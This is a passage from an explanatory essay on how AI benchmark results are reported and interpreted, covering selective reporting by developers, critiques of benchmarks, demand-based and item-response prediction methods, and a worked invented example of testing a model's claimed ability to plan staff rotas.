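A benchmark can also cover its subject unevenly. For *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) sorted the questions in 19 benchmarks into topics and measured how evenly 36 models performed across them. They found that biology dominates ARC-Easy at the expense of physics, chemistry and geography. A model that knows mainly biology could therefore outscore one with broader scientific knowledge. A researcher who took ARC-Easy for a general science test might then wrongly conclude that scientific knowledge was unrelated to the second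 model's other strengths.

GPQA Diamond contains only chemistry (47%), physics (43%) and biology (10%) questions. Its makers wanted them for experiments on supervising AI systems whose answers even experts struggle to check, but developers cite its scores as evidence of broad knowledge and reasoning.

### When a table of benchmarks is itself a demonstration

A developer chooses which tests to include in an announcement, even if every figure in it comes from a systematic test. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025.

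Of the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer each, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements analysed. Readers therefore often had no rival's score for comparison.

Developers also labelled benchmarks inconsistently. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai also called it a test of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models, and OpenAI accounted for ten of these.

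Choosing which benchmarks to report can make a weaker model look stronger, as repeated attempts can. Suppose a model has only a 30% chance of beating its rival on any one benchmark, and its developer runs 20. If the results are independent, the model will win about six on average, and it has a 76% chance of winning at least five. If the developer reports only five wins, every number in the table will be accurate, but a reader would conclude that the weaker model was the better one. Real benchmark results are correlated, so the chance would differ, but the table would still be misleading.

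Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks act more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. Their data show that announcements are hard to compare, but not how much better the selection makes each model look, because nobody outside the companies knows all the results they left out. Some differences between announcements have innocent reasons. For example, a model may have been built for programming, or an older test may have become saturated. The study covers only announcements, and the longer technical documents may contain more results.

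Criticism of a test's quality doesn't seem to deter developers much from citing it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test in developers' announcements came after FutureHouse published its estimate.

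Independent leaderboards avoid much of this selection because they run the same tests on every model. The correlations Zhu calculated from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, for example, don't depend on which scores each developer chose to publish.

### Fodor's case against benchmarks

Fodor goes further and argues that benchmark scores are not a reliable indicator of general cognitive ability at all. His argument has three main parts:

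- Developers design and train models to do well on benchmarks. He invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and compares the result to coaching for an IQ test, which raises the score but makes it less useful for predicting other results.
- Few benchmark makers provide evidence that high scores go with success at real work. In one set of interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks to make decisions about models, most doubted that the scores were relevant to their own tasks.
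- Models often fail when someone changes a question in a way that shouldn't matter. In the studies he cites, ChatGPT changed 20–40% of its answers after slight rewording, and the order of multiple-choice options shifted models' accuracy by up to 25 percentage points.

A model's score on one benchmark helps predict its rank on others. It would be a poor guide if developers had coached models for each benchmark separately, without improving anything broader. Kearns found that scores on different tasks still correlated moderately after removing the effect of model size. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports high agreement in how most mathematics benchmarks rank models. Zhu also forecast benchmark scores well from the other scores on the leaderboard.

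Part of this agreement could arise because developers train for every benchmark at once. Zhang and colleagues found that benchmark rankings also agree with how well base models predict text written after their release. That result is harder to explain by training for benchmarks, because the models could not have memorised the text.

Some of Fodor's examples are weaker now because much of his evidence concerns ChatGPT, GPT-4 and older models. He also objected that FrontierMath checks only a final numerical answer, so a model might reach it by a sophisticated guess. That objection doesn't apply to GPT-6 Astra's proofs of at least a few open Erdős problems, because a computer checked every step. The proofs don't settle whether the model understands mathematics as a person does, which is a separate part of Fodor's argument.

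The second part of his case is the hardest to answer. Correlated benchmark scores are evidence of a shared ability to do well on benchmarks, and tasks with clear instructions and a known answer may leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Even Zhu's "economic" benchmarks are simulations or prepared tasks.

Scores are also better for ranking models than for measuring how far apart they are. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* argues that a typical benchmark can loosely order models and record milestones, but that the size of a gain depends on the mix of tasks its makers happened to choose. A rise from 40% to 80% doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become twice as capable, or that it will complete 80% of a company's work. Fodor is right to reject such inferences, but we don't need them to claim that models ranking highly on one test usually rank highly on others.

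*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is more favourable to benchmarks. It argues that they have driven progress despite long-standing complaints about gaming, but now face a crisis. More correlations between benchmarks cannot settle the question. To test Fodor's claim directly, researchers would have to give many models the same real work, have specialists rank the results, and compare that ranking with the one from benchmarks.

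## How should an evaluator check a striking success?

An evaluator should find out how often the model succeeds on the original task, whether the success extends to similar tasks, and whether the model's other results would have predicted it. Each check supports a different claim. In an invented example, a developer claims in a post that its new model can plan staff rotas. The post shows the model solving a scheduling puzzle about a clinic with nine nurses and 14 rules, one of which is that nobody may work a morning straight after a night. The model writes a weekly rota that obeys all the rules.

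### Settle the claim first

The claim "can plan staff rotas" is too vague to test, so the evaluator replaces it with the claim that the model finds a valid rota at least 80% of the time when given a problem in plain English with 6 to 12 staff and up to 20 rules. A program will check each rota, and any broken rule counts as a failure. The evaluator also decides in advance to run the original puzzle 20 times and 40 variants once each.

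Doing this before any new runs matters because failures are easy to explain away afterwards. Someone who has seen the model fail on a rota for lorry drivers may decide that the claim never covered lorry drivers. Fixing the number of runs in advance also prevents the evaluator from stopping when the results happen to look good.

### Ask what happened before the success

The evaluator asks the developer how many attempts the model made, at this puzzle and at others, and who chose the attempt shown in the post. They also ask about any hints in the prompt, the software around the model and the spending limit, because a fair repeat has to use the same conditions.

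Suppose the developer answers that the model tried 25 puzzles once each and solved five, and that an employee chose the neatest of the five. The prompt contained no hints, and each attempt had a limit of $1. This answer is already more useful than the post, because it gives the model's success rate on the developer's own puzzles as 20%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 41%.

If the developer doesn't answer, the evaluator can still do new runs and count how many succeed. But a low success rate would be harder to interpret, because the original attempt might have had a larger budget or better tools.

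### Repeat the original task

The evaluator gives the model the same puzzle 20 times, in a new conversation each time, and the model solves it 12 times. The success rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. The evaluator doesn't count the published success, because a failure would not have prompted the test.

These runs show that the model's success was not a rare accident. They support the claim that it solves this puzzle, under these conditions, between about a third and four fifths of the time. All 20 runs used the same rota, so they don't show how well the model handles others. Another 60 repeats would roughly halve the width of the interval but would still test only one puzzle, so the money is better spent on variants.

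### Change one feature at a time

The evaluator writes five variants of the puzzle for each of eight kinds of change and checks that every variant has a solution. Each variant changes only one feature, such as the names, the number of rules or the wording, which helps to locate the cause of a failure. Castillo's grid of animals and vehicles served a similar purpose for the pelican.

| What changes | Successes |
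|---|---|
| Names of the staff | 4 of 5 |
| Order of the rules | 3 of 5 |
| Wording of the rules | 1 of 5 |
| Setting, from nurses to lorry drivers | 1 of 5 |
| One rule, so that the original rota breaks it | 0 of 5 |
| Number of staff | 0 of 5 |
| Number of days | 0 of 5 |
| Number of rules | 0 of 5 |

The model solves 9 of the 40 variants, or 22.5%, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval from about 11% to 38%. That interval is too narrow because the formula assumes 40 independent results, and variants of the same kind tend to succeed or fail together. Once the model has failed four variants that change the number of staff, a fifth failure of that kind adds little information.

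Survey statisticians correct for this with a figure called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variants in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. In this table ρ is about 0.4, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6. The 40 variants contain about as much information as 15 independent ones (40 / 2.6), and the interval widens to roughly 6–50%.

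Even the wider interval applies only to altered versions of this puzzle. All 40 variants are based on the same nine nurses and 14 rules, so the evaluator cannot use them to estimate how much unrelated rota problems differ. To learn the model's average success rate on rotas in general, the evaluator would do better to write 40 puzzles from scratch. The variants are more useful for finding out why the model succeeds on this puzzle.

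Each row has only five variants, so a single row is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval is 28% to 99% for 4 successes out of 5, and 0% to 52% for 0 out of 5. Comparing groups of rows gives stronger evidence. The model solved 7 of the 10 variants that changed only the names or the order, but none of the 20 in the last four rows. Some of those 20 had fewer staff or fewer rules than the original, so greater difficulty can't fully explain the failures.

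### Predict success from the task's demands

Whether 60% or 22.5% is surprising depends on what an evaluator would expect from the model's other results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for working this out, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Nature published a later version in 2026.

ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. Another measures how uncommon the question is, because a model may have memorised a common one. The last measures how long a competent person would need to answer it. ADeLe also gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

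*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that the ratings describe what a fully competent solver needs to answer correctly, not how many models get the question right. Zhou and colleagues intend level 3 to mean that a group of 1,000 people would be about 95% likely to include someone who could answer the question, and level 4 to mean that the group would have to be 10,000 for the same likelihood. Nobody tested groups of that size; GPT-4o assigned the levels using written descriptions and three examples of each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

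The battery contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To build a model's ability profile, an evaluator takes four steps:

1. The model answers all the questions.
2. For each scale and level, the evaluator keeps only the questions at that level which have no higher rating on another scale. A level 3 biology question that requires level 5 mathematics, for example, would not count towards biology.
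3. The evaluator plots the share of correct answers at each level and fits an S-shaped curve to it.
4. The area under the curve is the model's ability on that scale. It is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would be the same.

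Some apparent contradictions between test results disappear when an evaluator considers what each test demands. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* reports that a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also requires specialist knowledge, according to ratings of its demands.

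High ability estimates are less certain than they look on a chart. The battery has few questions above level 5, and the curve has to fall to zero at an imaginary level 20, which gets half the total weight in the fit. An estimate of 7 therefore depends heavily on that assumption.

### How accurate the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program, a random forest, for each of 15 models. Each program learned from the ratings of past questions and whether its model got them right, then estimated the model's chance of success on other questions. The models ranged from OpenAI's old Babbage-002, which answered 10% of the questions correctly, to o1, which answered 84%.

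The main measure of accuracy was the AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. The baseline was a small Llama model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question.

| Questions to predict | ADeLe, average of 15 models | Fine-tuned Llama, average | ADeLe for GPT-4o | ADeLe for o1 |
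|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

(The averages give more weight to models with higher scores.)

ADeLe has no advantage in ranking questions from familiar tasks, but it gains one that grows as the questions become less familiar. Its predicted percentages were also closer to the actual success rates on new benchmarks, differing by about 4 points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. Its training took 4 seconds on a laptop processor instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor, not counting the work of rating the questions.

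Microsoft's claim that ADeLe predicts the performance of models like GPT-4o on new tasks with about 88% accuracy is misleading. The figure is probably the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 in the preprint. If so, it isn't the share of predictions that were right, and it doesn't apply to new tasks.

Predictions worsened most for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail, and expect a broader test battery to help. That is plausible but untested. For now, the method is weakest for strong models on unusual tasks, which are the most likely source of striking demonstrations.

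Some of the predictive power also has little to do with ability. In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou and colleagues report that a program could predict success fairly well from only how common a question is, how long it takes and how easy it is to guess. They think this suggests that memory, length and answer format explain a good deal of models' success on existing benchmarks.

### Compare the prediction with the result

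Suppose a program of this kind predicts that the model has a 20% chance of solving the original rota puzzle and an average chance of 21% on the 40 variants. The model's 60% success rate on the original looks like a large residual. If its true success rate were 20%, it would solve the puzzle in 12 or more of 20 repeats only about once in 10,000 tests.

But a prediction of 20% means that about a fifth of the model's answers to similar puzzles will be right, not that it will solve each puzzle a fifth of the time. The model might solve one puzzle in five nearly always and the others never. The developer picked its example from the puzzles that the model had solved, so a high success rate on repeated attempts at that puzzle isn't very surprising.

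The variants make a fairer comparison because the evaluator chose them without knowing whether the model would solve them. The model scored 22.5% on them, close to the predicted 21%. This is no sign that the model is better at rotas than expected from its other abilities, but the interval of 6–50% is wide enough that it could still have a moderate advantage.

ADeLe could not have predicted the pattern within the grid. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two phrasings of a question usually get the same ratings even if the model answers them differently. A program that uses only the ratings would predict about the same chance of success on the variants with new names as on those with new wording, but the model solved four with new names and one with new wording.

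### Predict many scores from a few questions

Building an ADeLe profile takes thousands of answers from the new model. Even a reduced question set, with most near-duplicates removed, has 6,179 questions. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that needs only 16 answers if many other models have already taken the same tests.

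The method belongs to item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its simple form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1 and the ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%. Krumdick and colleagues use three abilities instead of one. The first affects every question, and each question has its own weights for the other two.

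They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. In each trial they fitted the equation to 55 of the models and treated the other ten as new models, which answered one question at a time. After every answer, a program updated its estimate of the model's abilities and chose the next question expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the scores being predicted.

After 16 questions, the method predicted each new model's scores on 112 tasks the model had not attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the average error was below 6 points. Part of this error is noise in the scores. If a model gets half of a task's 128 questions right, chance alone moves its score by about 3.5 points on average, so even a perfect forecast would miss by that much.

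The method needed even fewer tokens when it chose questions partly by how many tokens they use. It brought the error down to 7 points with 22,000 tokens, compared with 141,000 when it ignored token use. Choosing only the questions that use the fewest tokens worked much worse. The method takes a lot of computation to set up, though, because 55 models answering every question produce about 6 million answers. Krumdick and colleagues have published their data, so other evaluators don't have to repeat this step.

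### Why a good average can miss the exception

An average error of 7 points can include a huge error on one task. If the method missed by 6 points on 111 tasks and by 60 points on the last, its average error would be 6.5. Someone who looked only at the average would think it had worked equally well everywhere.

The method is also likely to miss exceptional results. It learns from 55 models which abilities tend to go together, then assumes that a new model follows the same pattern. With only 16 answers from the new model, its estimates stay close to what was typical of the earlier ones. If only the new model has a skill, the earlier data can't reflect it, and the 16 questions may not test it. In terms of the one-factor equation, the method predicts the shared part of a score and has almost no information about the specific part.

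Krumdick and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, which specialises in mathematics, was the hardest model to predict. The three-ability version predicted it much better than the single-ability version, so including more abilities helps when other models share some of the unusual strength. Zhu's forecasts of one benchmark from eleven others have the same limitation.

An evaluator should use a low-effort prediction as a baseline for a striking result, not as a test of it. If the method predicts 20% on rota problems and a direct test gives 70%, the gap shows that the result is unusual. An evaluator who relied on the prediction alone would record 20% and miss the model's much higher score.

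### Look for the cause of a surprise

A large residual can have an ordinary explanation even after a thorough direct test. The evaluator should read some of the answers, check that the grading program tests every rule, and search online for the puzzle and its solution. If other models were tested with different software or a smaller budget, the evaluator should retest them under the same conditions.

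Memorisation is the main explanation to check in the rota example, because the model could handle new names and a new order but few other changes. A model that had memorised the original rota could fill in new names without solving anything. The five variants with one altered rule are the best test of this, since a correct answer to the original puzzle is wrong for all of them. If three of the model's five answers are the original rota, unchanged, it was probably recalling a solution, and its 60% success rate on the original puzzle is poor evidence that it can plan.

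If the residual had been on the variants instead, the evaluator would have had more reason to suspect a real strength. The evaluator could then use ten new puzzles, by an author who had never seen the original, to test whether it extended further. The developer might also have trained the model on thousands of rota problems. The skill would still be real and useful to a clinic, but the training would explain why it was out of line with the model's other abilities.

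### When each run is expensive

At $1 a run, the whole test costs $60. If the claim were instead that the model can reorganise a hospital's staffing over several months, each run might cost $300 and take an expert a day to assess. Sixty runs would then cost $18,000 and take 60 working days. Few evaluators could spare that much money and time, and many would settle for about ten runs.

The two prediction methods are little help here. Krumdick and colleagues tested mostly short tasks with clear right answers, and they warn that longer tasks may require abilities their questions don't cover. ADeLe's battery also has few tasks in which a model must act, see what happens and adapt.

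An evaluator who has ten runs and wants an average success rate should usually try ten different hospitals once each. Suppose the model's true success rate varies between hospitals, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 points. Testing ten hospitals once each would give an estimate with a standard error of about 16 points. Testing two hospitals five times each would give a standard error of about 25 points, because the result would depend so much on which two the evaluator picked. Repeats are worthwhile when the question is whether the model is consistent, or when preparing a new task takes much more work than another run.

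Ten runs can't measure a success rate precisely, but they can refute a strong claim. If the model succeeded at only four of the ten hospitals, that would be strong evidence against the claim of 80% reliability, since a model that reliable would succeed at four or fewer less than 1% of the time. Confirming the claim is harder, because establishing a rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence would take 14 successes in a row.

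An observer of a long run can also record more than a pass or a fail, including which stages the model completed, where it went wrong, whether it noticed, and how much help it needed. These details showed two things that a benchmark with a thousand short questions would not have shown. AISI could tell that Mythos Preview had got stuck before it reached Cooling Tower's industrial equipment, and Kirgis and colleagues could distinguish competent engineering from acceptable research.

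Close observation can turn back into anecdote. An observer who expects the model to succeed may call a failure a near miss, and a reader may give a vivid log of one run more weight than the other nine results. Evaluators can reduce this risk by writing the marking scheme beforehand, having the experts mark human work alongside the model's without knowing which is which, and publishing every run. Some uncertainty will remain because there are only ten tasks.

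For most striking claims about long projects, an evaluator can learn more by closely observing a few such projects than by running a large benchmark of short tasks. The benchmark estimates a success rate more precisely, but for a different kind of task. Large samples become essential when a user needs to know that failures are rare.

### Report the counts and word the claim to match

The report should give the number of successes and attempts for each part of the test, with intervals. It should also state the model version, the full prompt, the tools, the spending limit, the marking rules and who chose the tasks. The attempts should include runs that crashed or hit the spending limit. If three of the eight failed repeats had hit the $1 limit and the evaluator left them out, the success rate on the original puzzle would rise from 60% to 71%.

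| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The published rota | The model has solved this puzzle at least once. |
| 5 of the developer's 25 puzzles | The model solved 20% of these puzzles at the first attempt. |
| 12 of 20 repeats | With the same prompt and a $1 limit, the model solves this puzzle about 60% of the time (36–81%). |
| 9 of 40 variants | The model solves about 22% of altered versions of this puzzle, given an equal mix of these eight changes (roughly 6–50%). |

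The evaluator was testing whether the model finds a valid rota at least 80% of the time. On the original puzzle, 80% is just inside the interval, so the repeats alone don't rule it out. The results on the variants count against that rate, even with the wider interval, at least for rota problems similar to this one.

The word "can" causes much of the confusion, because it fits both a model that succeeded once and a model that almost never fails. "Has solved" is safer for a single success, and a success rate is better still if someone has counted the attempts. The conditions belong in the same sentence as the rate, because people who quote a result often leave out the sentence after it. For the rota model, the evaluator might write, "With a $1 limit, the model solved one published rota puzzle in 12 of 20 attempts and altered versions of it in 9 of 40, and some of its wrong answers suggest that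 it had memorised the original."
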